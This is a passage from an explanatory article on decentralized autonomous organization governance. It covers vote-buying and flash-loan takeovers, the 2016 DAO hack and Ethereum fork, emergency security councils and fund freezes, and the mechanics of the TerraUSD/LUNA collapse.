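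Kitzler and colleagues also looked for sudden changes in who held the tokens. For 8,116 proposals, they recalculated the result using what each voter had owned on each of the previous 100 days, while keeping each voter's choice the same. The leading option changed at least once for 1,202 proposals (15%), and changes became more frequent as the vote approached. Some voters may have been buying tokens to swing the result, but the pattern could also reflect ordinary trading or people moving tokens between their own addresses before voting. The researchers say it needs further study.

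### Voting power and token returns

Madhwal and colleagues found little sign that concentrated voting power affects token prices, as one might expect if investors thought it was dangerous. Among 28 DAOs with an actively traded token, those with a higher total token value had more delegates (a rank correlation of 0.55) and more token holders (0.61). Total token value was only weakly correlated with the concentration of voting power, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (−0.12), and this correlation could easily be due to chance.

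Across 43 DAOs, the index had no statistically detectable relationship with average monthly returns. In a sample of 27 DAOs, Bitcoin price movements accounted for 25.9% of the variation in monthly returns. Adding the index and the number of delegates raised this to only 26.2%.

The researchers also examined token prices around the end of 1,806 votes. Over the 11 days centred on the close of voting, tokens did about 1.7% worse against Bitcoin than they did at other times. When the researchers removed overlapping periods, the estimate fell to about 1.5% and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14).

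Governance could still affect a token's value despite these results. With only 28 DAOs, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It also compared voting power in October 2026 with returns going back to 2021, when different people may have held the votes. And if traders already know that a DAO's voting power is concentrated, the token's price should reflect it, so there is no reason to expect unusually high or low returns afterwards.

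Advance knowledge of a particular proposal may be worth more. Balietti and colleagues report that Cong's team found that people who managed proposals made 9.5% more than the market by trading on inside information, while other voters made no significant short-term gain.

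## Case reports: exploited code and captured votes

Reports of thefts and takeovers show how people have taken control of DAOs and who managed to stop them. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) describe 28 incidents in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). Fourteen involved a large holding of voting tokens, nine involved faulty code, nine exploited voters' habits or the websites they vote through, and four involved bribes. These counts add up to more than 28 because some incidents combined several methods.

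The researchers found these incidents by searching papers, audits, news and social media and by asking experts, so the list can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Small losses may be missing from it, and an attacker who studies a DAO's safeguards and gives up leaves no record.

### The DAO and the Ethereum fork

The DAO was a venture fund without managers. Investors paid ether, Ethereum's currency, into a smart contract and received tokens that let them vote on projects. Contractors would submit proposals, volunteer "curators" would check who the contractors were and whether the projects were legal, and any profits would go back to the token holders. Having investors make the spending decisions themselves was meant to remove the risk of managers wasting their money.

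The DAO's token sale opened on 30 April 2016 and ran for 28 days. By 21 May, more than 11,000 investors had put in over $150 million. The fund raised 11.5 million ether, about 14% of all the ether then in existence. Its largest investor held less than 4% of the tokens, so its problems did not come from concentrated voting power.

The problem was that the contract paid a member's withdrawal before reducing the member's recorded balance. The recipient could be another program, which could respond to the payment by immediately requesting it again. Because the balance had not yet changed, the contract would pay a second time, and the cycle could repeat. The usual remedy is to update the balance before paying.

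In May, researchers called for a moratorium on The DAO because of several weaknesses in its design. On 9 June a developer publicly described the repeated-payment flaw, and three days later Stephan Tual, one of the project's leaders, said the funds were safe. Programmers had proposed fixes by 14 June, but the members still had to approve them. On 17 June an attacker began withdrawing money and took 3.6 million ether (worth about $50 million at the time), nearly a third of the fund.

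The money could still be recovered because it had gone into a subsidiary fund, and The DAO's rules prevented anyone from withdrawing from a new subsidiary for 28 days. Volunteers used the time to try to rescue the ether still in The DAO before someone else took it the same way, while investors and developers argued about whether to reverse the transfer.

Those who opposed a reversal said that "code is law". In their view, the attacker's conduct might be unethical, but it was valid because the contract allowed the withdrawals and investors had agreed to be bound by it. Supporters of a reversal saw the code as an attempt to write down an agreement, and thought nobody had agreed to let one member take a third of the fund. They also thought that users would lose trust in Ethereum if the loss stood. Opponents worried about trust too, because a ledger is less useful if an entry can be undone when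 enough people dislike it.

The DAO's members had no procedure for undoing the transfer. Ethereum's developers undid it by writing a new version of the network's software with one irregular change, which moved The DAO's ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. This kind of change, called a hard fork, takes effect only for people who install the new version, so everyone running Ethereum's software had to choose whether to install it.

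On 15 July, at short notice, ether holders could vote in a poll weighted by how much ether they owned. Holders of only 5.5% of all ether voted. Of the votes cast, 87% favoured the fork, and about a quarter of those came from a single address. The fork went ahead on 20 July, and investors could recover almost everything. Feichtinger and colleagues write that the majority of the Ethereum community decided to fork. The poll alone is poor evidence for this, since the votes in favour represented less than 5% of all ether. Most users and businesses then moved to the new version, which is better evidence.

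Some users refused the change and kept running the old software. Their branch of the ledger, on which the attacker kept the money, became Ethereum Classic. The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind the software, applied its trademark to the altered branch. Ethereum Classic still operates, but its smaller size has made it easier to attack. In 2019 and 2020, people who controlled most of its computing power rewrote recent entries and spent the same coins twice.

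### Four votes that followed the rules

The attack on The DAO exploited a mistake in its code. In other cases, the voting contract counted the votes and carried out the result as designed, which led to a seizure or an attempted seizure.

**Build Finance** was a small DAO that funded new ventures. On 9 February 2022 a token holder proposed giving themselves the power to create new BUILD tokens. Someone warned the DAO's chat room, and members voted the proposal down. The next day the holder moved the tokens to a different wallet and tried again. This time nobody noticed, and the proposal passed. The new controller issued more than a billion tokens and exchanged them for the other currencies in public trading pools, making about $470,000. Members asked for the money back without success, and they could not change the rules because they had lost control of the voting.

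On 17 April 2022, an attacker used a flash loan to win a vote at **Beanstalk**, a stablecoin protocol. In a flash loan, a smart contract lends without security, and the whole transaction is cancelled unless the borrower repays within it. The borrower therefore needs almost no money of their own. Flash loans are useless in a vote that lasts a week, but Beanstalk had an emergency rule that let two thirds of the votes execute a proposal at once. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion, reached two thirds and passed a proposal that emptied the protocol. The proposal's text described a donation to Ukraine. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

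Nobody reversed the loss. When Beanstalk restarted that August, the power to carry out decisions had moved to a multisignature wallet. The danger had been public since at least October 2020, when a group used a flash loan to rush a harmless proposal through MakerDAO, which then added safeguards.

**Tornado Cash** is a service that mixes users' payments to hide where the money came from. In May 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal that closely resembled one its DAO had already accepted, but with an added feature that let the attacker replace the proposal's code after the vote. The voters approved it. According to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023), the attacker used the hidden code to obtain fake votes. These numbered about 1.2 million, against roughly 700,000 genuine votes, so the attacker could win any vote and withdraw the tokens that members had locked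 up. Within a week, however, the attacker chose to return control to the members by proposing to cancel the fake votes, and the proposal passed.

**Compound** is one of the largest lending protocols. In July 2024 a group of token holders asked Compound's DAO to put 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group ran. Voters had rejected two earlier versions, with fewer votes against the second than the first. The third passed by 682,191 votes to about 634,000.

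Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, traced the winning votes. Over four months, 29 addresses had received about 564,000 COMP from exchanges, and the group behind the proposal had borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Forum members had suspected the group of holding only about 325,000. About 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, which left opponents little time to respond. No one at Compound could veto the result. The group withdrew the proposal within days, after negotiations over a plan to share the protocol's revenue with COMP holders. Compound's voters later gave a designated body a veto.

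### Takeovers in 2026

Attackers were still using these methods in 2026, sometimes at very low cost. *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов. Хакеры обманули систему голосования в BonkDAO* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July attackers bought enough votes to take about $20 million from BonkDAO. On 23 August an attacker drained about $8.5 million from the lending platform Term Finance, according to *Ethereum Based DeFi Lending Protocol Term Finance Suffers Setback* (Faridi, 2026). The votes cost about $951. *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (Whale Alert, 2026) adds that the attacker needed no bug in the code. Term then revoked the governance roles and closed the affected vaults to new deposits.

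In October someone took over Hifi Finance with a last-minute vote, created 25 million governance tokens and moved about $1 million in collateral, as a blockchain researcher known as Spreek explained in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*. Hifi had been exposed to such a takeover since at least March 2024, when Feichtinger and colleagues found that three addresses each held more Hifi tokens than all its delegates' votes combined, and that nobody could cancel a proposal.

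The September attack on Neutron, a blockchain that was being wound down, ended much as the attack on The DAO did. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on tokens and won control of two applications whose contracts held $9.5 million. Neutron stopped, and then the companies that run the computers of Cosmos Hub, a larger network connected to Neutron, halted that network for about 24 hours. During the halt, they moved some 1.73 million of Cosmos Hub's coins from the attacker's wallet to a multisignature wallet that a group of them controlled. The attacker got away with $1.8 million. In both 2016 and 2026, the people who recovered the money ran the underlying network, and the organization's own rules had not given them that role.

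### What made the takeovers possible

| Case | Where the votes came from | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Build Finance, 2022 | Tokens, some of them bought on exchanges | Nothing |
| Beanstalk, 2022 | A loan lasting one transaction | Nothing |
| Tornado Cash, 2023 | Code hidden in an approved proposal | The attacker gave control back |
| Compound, 2024 | Tokens bought and borrowed over four months | A negotiated withdrawal |
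| Term Finance, 2026 | Tokens bought for about $951 | Term revoked the governance roles after the loss |
| Neutron, 2026 | Tokens bought for $20,200 | Network operators halted two blockchains |

Low turnout makes votes cheap to win. Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens priced at $0.10 and $4 million in other assets, and that holders of 5 million tokens usually vote. A newcomer who buys 6 million tokens for $600,000 can outvote them and pass a proposal to take the $4 million. Even if the tokens then become worthless, the newcomer is $3.4 million ahead. If holders of 45 million tokens voted against the proposal, the newcomer would have to spend more than $4.5 million to win, and the attack would lose money. Buying on this scale would also push up the price.

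Turnout is about this low in the typical DAO, but most of the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined in March 2024 were unattractive targets by the researchers' measure, which compares the treasury with the value of the delegated votes. Many treasuries consist mainly of the DAO's own token, whose price would probably collapse in an attack. The exception was Ampleforth, whose other assets were worth about five times its delegated votes. But this measure does not cover the danger at Term, Neutron and Hifi, where the votes gave access to customers' deposits or collateral as well as the organization's own money.

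A higher quorum makes an attack more expensive, but it can also prevent a DAO from making decisions once its voters have left. In October 2026, a proposal to close Abracadabra, which once held over $6 billion, fell short of the quorum of 3 billion tokens. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the proposal passed on the second attempt, after the quorum was cut to 300 million tokens, which were worth only about $26,000.

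Under Beanstalk's emergency rule, there was no delay between the vote and the payment. Pahari and colleagues studied 48 DAOs, 24 of which had binding votes on the blockchain. Nine of those 24 executed decisions as soon as they passed. Only four of the 48 had a defence against a rush of late votes like the one at Compound. Angle, Origin and Frax extend the vote if it reaches the quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the final day.

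A delay is useful only if someone reviews proposals during it. The second vote at Build Finance succeeded because the members had stopped paying attention. In August 2026 the exchange Binance said it had helped to stop a proposal that threatened a DAO's $1.2 million treasury, with less than 48 hours to go. According to the company's own account, relayed by Faridi (2026) in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, its monitoring system had spotted the proposal, which the DAO's members had apparently missed.

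People can also rent votes. Anyone who borrows COMP gets its votes, and the service Paladin rents out votes without the tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues found that Paladin's pools were too small for an attack that used only votes rented there. Renting matters because a borrower does not lose money when the token's price falls.

Few voters read a proposal's code. Before robbing Synthetify in 2023, an attacker filed more than 20 junk proposals over two months to see whether anyone would vote on them, and nobody else did. Voters also approve honest proposals without reading the code, as when Compound's voters passed a faulty upgrade in 2021 that handed out tokens by mistake. Professional audits only partly solve this, because almost all the serious problems they uncover are bugs, and auditors seldom consider whether someone could buy the votes.

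Pahari and colleagues argue that DAOs need someone who can veto a proposal. Among the 28 incidents, they count ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens, and say that in all five that failed, a trusted party could veto or refuse to carry out the decision. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an exception, Indexed Finance. In November 2023 its members narrowly outvoted one attacker after a founder called for help. A second attacker, with more tokens, was winning when the members threatened to pass a proposal that would have locked up the money permanently. That attacker settled for about $10,000. The DAO handed control to a multisignature wallet only afterwards.

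A veto is not enough by itself either. Yuan Finance had one in 2021, but nobody used it in time to stop the first attack. Still, 15 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues sampled in May 2024 had no such check, and seven, including Uniswap, shared all the weaknesses that the Compound group had used. Some of these DAOs may have changed their rules since.

### The defence of open takeovers

The buyers at Compound acquired tokens that were openly for sale and won a vote under published rules, so they did not steal anything. Arguably, this is how tradable votes are supposed to work. An investor who thinks an ordinary company's managers are wasting its assets can buy shares and vote them out, and that threat gives managers a reason to do better. A DAO with an idle treasury and absent voters seems to need this discipline even more.

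Two cases support the argument. DigixDAO's token holders voted to dissolve it and share out its ether, which was worth more than all the tokens together. Yam Finance's token traded at $0.11 in 2022, when each token's share of the treasury was worth $0.25. Holders voted to let people exchange tokens for their share. The team called for another vote, but holders won the right to exchange a few months later. Anyone who had bought tokens to bring about either result would have made money, but so would every other holder.

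That is the difference between these votes and the seizures. Feichtinger and colleagues do not count it as an attack when a majority divides the treasury among all holders in proportion to their tokens. A company raider normally profits by making the shares more valuable. The buyer in the earlier example owns 6% of the tokens but keeps all of the money, and so profits by making the tokens worthless. The defence is weaker still when the attacker borrows the votes, as at Beanstalk, and so has no lasting stake in the organization. It also assumes that the losers could have voted, but many people who deposit money in a protocol own none of its governance tokens and so could not vote.

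The Compound proposal is harder to classify because the group behind it presented it as an investment for the whole DAO but would have run the product itself. Shareholders in a company could ask a court to review a deal like that, while Compound's members had to negotiate.

Giving someone a veto also creates a risk. At Venus, another lending protocol, a 2021 proposal offered $29 million in tokens to anyone who supported handing control to a new team. The proposal won a majority, but the developers cancelled it. They probably saved the treasury, but they could use the same power to cancel any decision they disliked.

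Some DAOs protect the minority without a veto, by letting it leave with its share of the treasury. A large group of members left Nouns, a DAO that sells digital artworks, and took a proportional part of the treasury with them. This works for dividing money but helps less at a lending protocol, where the vote also sets the terms of everyone's loans, which departing members cannot take a share of.

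## Founders, signing keys and emergency councils

In organizations described as autonomous, founders, companies and small committees may keep the power to veto proposals, replace a protocol's code, stop it running or move the money in it. Madhwal and colleagues sort authority in a DAO into six layers: control of the agenda, voting (directly or through delegates), the thresholds a proposal must meet, the steps between approval and execution, emergency powers, and external dependencies such as oracles and the underlying blockchain. Counts of voting power cover only voting and thresholds, while the people in this table act mainly in the other four layers. The entries describe typical arrangements, since details vary between organizations.

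| Who | Layer | What they can do | How fast | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of an upgrade key | Execution | Replace the protocol's code | Minutes, or days with a timelock | Themselves, or a vote if the DAO's contract controls the key |
| Signers of a treasury wallet | Execution | Pay out money, or decline to | As soon as enough of them sign | Often only the signers themselves |
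| Pause guardian | Emergency | Stop some or all functions | Minutes to hours | Usually a vote |
| Security council | Emergency | Pause or rewrite code, sometimes move assets | Hours to days | A vote or an election |
| Foundation | Agenda | Spend its budget, sign contracts, call in a council | Days | Its directors, or a vote if its bylaws allow one |
| Founding company | Agenda | Write and propose upgrades | Weeks | Its shareholders; the DAO can only hire someone else |
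| Website operator | External dependency | Hide tokens or block addresses on its site | At once | Its owner; users can only go elsewhere |
| Validators | External dependency | Refuse transactions, halt the blockchain or adopt new software | Hours to freeze funds, weeks for a fork | Coin holders who withdraw their backing |

Smart contracts run as written, but many developers include a way to replace the code with a new version. The address that can do this holds the upgrade key. An upgrade needs a vote and usually a timelock if that address is the DAO's voting contract, or a few signatures if it is a multisignature wallet. When a DAO votes only off-chain, the signers of its treasury wallet are supposed to carry out the result, but no program makes them do it.

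Website operators have less power, but their decisions still affect most users. In 2021 Uniswap Labs removed about 100 tokens from its trading site. People could still trade them through the smart contracts, but had to find another site or write the transaction themselves. Voting sites also matter because off-chain polls rely on databases that are not tamper-proof, as Balietti and colleagues point out.

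Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found active functions for freezing funds in 16 of them and another 19 that could add one with fairly small changes. VeChain objected to the scan's description of it. Its validators, the operators who confirm blocks, do enforce a blocklist, but VeChain said that its community had voted for this in 2019 after a theft, and that no administrator could freeze an account alone.

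### Three emergency bodies compared

Madhwal and colleagues list five properties that determine whether an emergency power remains a narrow safety measure or becomes a rival centre of control. They are the power's scope, what activates it, the structure of the body that holds it, whether its effects are temporary or reversible, and how its holders are held accountable for using it.

The table applies these properties to three bodies. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and then settles them on Ethereum. Its DAO votes with a token called ARB. Aave is a lending protocol. StakeWise issues tokens that represent users' staked coins.

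| | Arbitrum's Security Council | Aave's guardians | StakeWise's emergency signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any change to the core contracts, including one that moves a user's assets | Pausing one market or the whole protocol | Destroying StakeWise tokens in one wallet and reissuing them in another |
| Activation | The members' judgement, often after a warning from the foundation | The guardians' judgement | The signers' judgement |
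| Structure | Nine of 12 members must sign | Multisignature wallet | Seven stakeholders, one of which is the core team |
| Reversibility and duration | Upgrades last until someone replaces them; frozen money stays put until a vote | Time-limited authority, and markets can reopen | The team called a vote to give up the power after using it |
| Accountability | Elections, and a public report on each action | Voters decide on repairs and reopening | Token holders vote on whether the power continues |

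Curve, a stablecoin exchange, gives its Emergency DAO even narrower powers. According to Elem and Talmon, this committee can stop the issue of new Curve tokens or pause a reserve that supports Curve's own stablecoin, but it can't freeze deposits or withdrawals.

Arbitrum's council has the widest powers of the four, and its published reports show how it uses them. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes an urgent upgrade on 13 October 2025 to address a bug in Stylus, a feature that lets developers write smart contracts in more programming languages. The foundation asked for the upgrade at 12:23 pm, and the work was complete by 2:30 pm.

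A second case took nearly three days. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (24 May 2026) describes a flaw that let anyone send a message that would have stripped the DAO of its ability to carry out constitutional votes, which upgrades require. The council could have cancelled the message during a mandatory seven-day wait, or restored the DAO's ability afterwards. It fixed the flaw by adding one check to the bridge between Arbitrum and Ethereum to block that particular message.

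The council has also acted as a precaution. On 2 October 2026, it stopped developers from activating new Stylus contracts because it feared AI attacks, but left existing contracts running (채, 2026, *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*).

These reports suggest that the 12 members are less independent than a group that size might seem. The foundation alerted them in both October 2025 and May 2026. Members can refuse to sign, but they may have only hours to check code that someone else wrote.

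It is also unclear how easily voters could remove the council against its will. ARB holders elect members in groups, and Arbitrum's 2023 constitution also let them dismiss a member early if turnout was high enough and five sixths of the votes cast were in favour. The code that runs these procedures can be faulty. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Labs Security Council Update* (2025), a review of planned changes to the elections, found that a duplicate nominee could end up in a group and possibly make the changeover fail. More importantly, the council can rewrite the contracts that would carry out a dismissal. The May patch blocked one message on the bridge that constitutional decisions have to cross, and nine members could in principle block another.

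### Compound in 2021 and Aave in 2023

In September 2021, voters at the lending protocol Compound approved Proposal 62, which changed how the protocol distributed its COMP token. An error in the new code caused it to pay some users far too much, putting about $80 million of COMP at risk. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had administrative controls to stop the distribution and that any change would take seven days to pass through governance. Before the correction took effect, someone called a public function that refilled the contract, which put more than $60 million of additional COMP at risk. Some recipients returned their tokens and others kept them.

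In November 2023 Aave learned of a vulnerability, and its guardians paused the affected markets within hours. Voters then handled the repair and the reopening. During the pause, people with money in those markets could not withdraw it.

Aave's design looks better in this comparison, but Aave had a warning, while Compound discovered its error when the payments began. Madhwal and colleagues add that the power to pause does not necessarily include the power to undo past actions. A guardian at Compound could have stopped later payments without recovering the earlier ones.

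In November 2025, a thief used the same attack on pools with and without a working pause at Balancer, a token exchange. Balancer's developers could pause each pool only for a fixed period after its launch, a limit meant to decentralize the exchange so that it would eventually run without them. Elem and Talmon report that this period had expired for an older set of pools, and the theft from them succeeded. The team could still pause a newer set, and did so in time to contain the loss. The time limit had removed the older pools' protection before anyone found the bug. Elem and Talmon recommend that such powers expire only after a protocol passes specified security tests.

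### The value of speed

Elem and Talmon also compiled 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They judged that emergency powers could have helped in 601 of them and found that someone had used such powers in 130. For 52 well-documented interventions, they compared who acted, how long it took and how well it worked.

| Who intervened | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
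| Keyholders | 38 | 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Councils and committees | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Votes or community-wide decisions | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The success rates do not show that voting is the best way to stop a theft, because in three of the five cases in the last row, including the Ethereum fork of 2016, the money was already frozen or stuck before the community decided what to do with it. Nine council cases are too few to establish that councils do better than keyholders, who may face faster attacks. The times are more informative, although they are measured only from when someone notices the problem, which took six days after the theft of $625 million from the Ronin network in 2022.

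The study also gives a formula for choosing between designs:

Expected cost = C + Σ p × (T × D + B)

C is the ongoing downside of having people who can intervene, such as lost trust. For each kind of attack, p is its probability, T is the time needed to contain it, D is the loss per hour and B is the disruption the intervention causes everyone else.

Suppose a protocol has a 10% chance of an attack in the next year, which would drain $1 million an hour until stopped, and that any intervention would cause $500,000 of disruption. Let C be the yearly cost of having a group with emergency powers at all, even if it never acts. Keyholders who need half an hour have an expected cost of 0.1 × ($0.5 million + $0.5 million), or $100,000, plus C. A council that needs 75 minutes has an expected cost of $175,000 plus its own C. A seven-day vote has no C, but its expected cost is about $16.9 million. Relying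 on votes alone would therefore make sense only if the council's C were more than about $16.7 million. The choice between keyholders and a council is much closer, because the council is better if its C is more than $75,000 lower, and nobody knows how to measure that difference. Elem and Talmon accept that C is an aid to thinking and can't be observed directly.

The formula also assumes that money drains at a steady rate. An attack that takes everything in one transaction is over before any person can respond, so a faster council would save only what a second attack might take.

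Signing keys also create a risk because thieves can steal them. In October 2024 attackers compromised the devices of people who held signing keys at Radiant Capital, a lending protocol, and took about $50 million. Radiant's council, which also relied on keyholders, limited the damage by pausing the protocol on three networks in just under two hours.

### Freezing stolen funds

Some interventions go beyond stopping a program and take assets out of a particular person's control. In May 2025 a thief stole about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators refused to process transactions from two of the thief's addresses, which froze $162 million. Cetus then asked for a vote on an upgrade that would recover the money. Votes were weighted by staked coins, the Sui Foundation abstained, and yes votes represented 90.9% of the stake. The money went to a multisignature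 wallet shared by Cetus, the foundation and a security firm. The vote gave the recovery a clear mandate, but the validators had frozen the money before anyone voted.

Arbitrum's council did something similar in April 2026, after a thief took $292 million from Kelp DAO, which issues tokens backed by staked ether. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council used a single transaction in which it added a function to a core contract that let it impersonate the thief's address, used that function to send 30,766 ether to an address that only a further governance decision could unlock, and restored the original code. The Foundation's report dates the freeze to the evening of 21 April, but it must have been the evening before, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on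 21 April. The council thus acted a day or two after the theft. NewsBTC reported that law enforcement helped identify the thief.

The DAO voted in May to release the ether to a fund for the theft's victims. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports 90.96% support and says a US court had restricted the transfer a week earlier because people with unpaid judgments against North Korea claimed the money. Nobody could have asked a court for this restriction if the council had been unable to move the ether.

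The largest test came on 29 October 2026, when hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether, which issues dollar stablecoins, froze $971 million of them 37 minutes after the main theft, and that its rival Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Arbitrum's council acted the next day, again by impersonating the thief's address. It secured 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). Together these were worth about $30 million, or half a percent of the amount stolen.

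The thieves kept about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. *Binance's $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) calculates that on one route they accepted a 12% loss for that safety, exchanging $325 million of Tether's stablecoin for about $285 million of ether.

Narrow freezes can also fail. After the Balancer theft, the Sonic network froze the suspected thief's account within two hours. Elem and Talmon found that another address still moved 78.5% of the money, using permissions the thief had signed. Flow, another blockchain, did better that December after someone created counterfeit tokens. Its validators halted the whole network, and Flow then restricted only the 1,060 addresses involved, fewer than one in 10,000.

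### Solend and the Arbitrum Foundation

An emergency override is easier to defend when it is used against a thief than against someone who has followed the rules. In June 2022, one user had supplied about 95% of the deposits of Solana's coin in Solend, a lending protocol on the Solana blockchain, and had borrowed $108 million against that deposit. The coin's price was falling, and if it fell much further, the protocol would automatically sell a large part of the user's deposit. Solend's developers feared that the sale would crash the market and leave other lenders with losses, so they asked token holders for emergency power to take over the account and sell the coins privately.

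The proposal passed with over 97% of the vote, most of it from a single wallet. The user had not stolen anything or broken any rule, and people outside Solend reacted with hostility. A second vote a day later cancelled the power before anyone had used it. Solend then addressed the same danger by limiting how much any one account could borrow, a rule that applied to everyone. The takeover was possible only because the developers could upgrade the code, though the vote made it look like a collective decision.

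In 2023, the Arbitrum Foundation and its voters clashed over money the foundation already had. Soon after the ARB token launched that March, holders were asked to approve the foundation's set-up, including a budget of 750 million ARB, worth nearly $1 billion. Voters then learned that the foundation had already sold 10 million ARB and lent another 40 million to a trading firm. The foundation said the vote was meant to ratify decisions already made. More than three quarters of the votes went against the proposal.

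The foundation partly gave way. It split up the proposal, promised not to touch the other 700 million ARB until voters had approved a budget, and accepted a schedule that released the tokens over several years. A separate proposal to make it return the 700 million failed. The voters had real influence because the foundation needed their approval, but no smart contract had stopped it from spending the first 50 million.

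### Is the decentralization nominal?

Critics argue that if nine people can move any user's money, users are trusting those nine, however many others vote on ordinary business. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, made the council's control over upgrades the main issue in the Binance case. In the forum discussion of the April freeze, one member who supported the freeze pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address. The council removed the function afterwards but could add it again for another purpose. Others asked for published rules on when the council may act and whether the authorities can ask it to.

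Defenders of the freeze reply that a full vote would have given the thief time to move the ether, and that everyone could have known about the council before using Arbitrum. One forum member called the freeze a middle path between having no emergency power and giving unlimited keys to people who answer to nobody. On this view, a narrow emergency power that voters can revoke makes it safe to leave the rest to code.

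That defence fits Aave and Curve better than Arbitrum. Curve's committee cannot freeze deposits even if all its members want to. Arbitrum's council used its power narrowly in April, but that restraint was voluntary. Public opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Elem and Talmon used software that counts positive and negative words to score 271 posts about interventions, and the average was nearly neutral, at +0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1.

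The critics' case against a particular council is stronger if the council can act without giving users time to withdraw, can change the rules for its own removal, or has used its powers in an ordinary business dispute. The last worry is realistic, since in 2025 the token issuer World Liberty Financial blocked an investor, Justin Sun, from moving about $107 million of its token. The defenders' case is stronger if the code limits what the council can do, or if the council has refused requests to intervene or complied when voters overruled it. StakeWise's move to give up its power after recovering $20.7 million also supports the defenders.

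Arbitrum's voters have to approve the release of frozen money, but this is a check on the council only if enough of them vote. In December 2026 a proposal to return the frozen assets to Binance had 160.6 million ARB in favour and needed 150 million for a quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). With 7% fewer votes it would have missed the quorum, and the emergency freeze that nine people had imposed would have continued with no end date.

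## The collapse of algorithmic stablecoins

TerraUSD (UST) was an algorithmic stablecoin and the best-known product of Terra, a blockchain that went live in 2019. Its promoters said that an automatic exchange with a second token, LUNA, would keep UST at one dollar. In May 2021, Terra's founder secretly arranged a rescue and told the public that the software had fixed the problem. A year later, UST and LUNA lost almost all their value in about a week.

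### The exchange between UST and LUNA

In 2018, Do Kwon and Daniel Shin founded Terraform Labs, the company that developed the Terra blockchain. LUNA was the blockchain's own coin, and its price moved freely. Holders could stake it to earn a share of transaction fees and vote on changes to the network. Terra's software exchanged one UST for one dollar's worth of newly issued LUNA, or one dollar's worth of LUNA for one newly issued UST, and destroyed whichever token the user handed over.

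Suppose UST slips to $0.98. A trader buys 1,000 UST for $980, exchanges them for $1,000 of new LUNA and sells the LUNA, making $20 before fees. The purchase pushes the price of UST up, and the exchange reduces the supply of UST. If UST rises to $1.02, a trader can buy $1,000 of LUNA, exchange it for 1,000 new UST and sell those for $1,020, which pushes the price back down. In both cases, traders restore the price because they profit from doing so, without anyone at the company having to make a decision.

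An oracle reported LUNA's price on outside exchanges every 30 seconds. If that price is P, redeeming R dollars of UST creates this much LUNA:

New LUNA = R ÷ P

The percentage growth in supply is the amount of newly minted LUNA divided by the amount that already exists. This equals R, the dollar value redeemed, divided by the market value of all LUNA, so a redemption that is harmless when LUNA's price is high can be ruinous when the price is low.

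| | LUNA at $60 | LUNA at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| LUNA in existence | 350 million | 400 million |
| Market value of all LUNA | $21 billion | $400 million |
| New LUNA when users redeem $1 billion of UST | 16.7 million | 1 billion |
| Effect on supply | Grows by 4.8% | Multiplies by 3.5 |
| New price if the total value stays the same | $57.27 | $0.29 |

The last row is based on the assumption that the total value stays the same as the number of coins grows. A second billion redeemed at $0.29 would then multiply the supply by 3.5 again. Eight such redemptions would take it from 400 million to about 9 trillion coins.

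Even this assumption is optimistic in a panic. A LUNA holder who expects a wave of redemptions does better to sell before it arrives. Selling lowers P, so each redeemed UST creates more LUNA, and the remaining holders have more reason to sell. UST holders see the token behind their coins losing value, so more of them redeem. This feedback loop, known as a "death spiral", destroys the value of LUNA through the same rule that removes surplus UST in a calm market.

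Redemptions of UST did not have to lower LUNA's price. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) compares UST to warrants, which let their owners buy newly issued shares in a company at a fixed price. Investors who understand that warrants will dilute their holdings pay less for the shares from the start, so the price need not fall when someone uses a warrant. Investors who understood that every UST was a claim on LUNA would likewise have paid less for LUNA. Social media discussions suggest that many did not understand this and valued LUNA with little regard to how much UST existed.

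Redemption could also return less than the "one dollar's worth" in the slogan. To stop people from manipulating the oracle price, Terra charged a fee that rose steeply once the day's exchanges passed a limit. Voters raised the limit several times, to $293 million a day by February 2022, but by then there were many billions of UST.

### Where the demand came from

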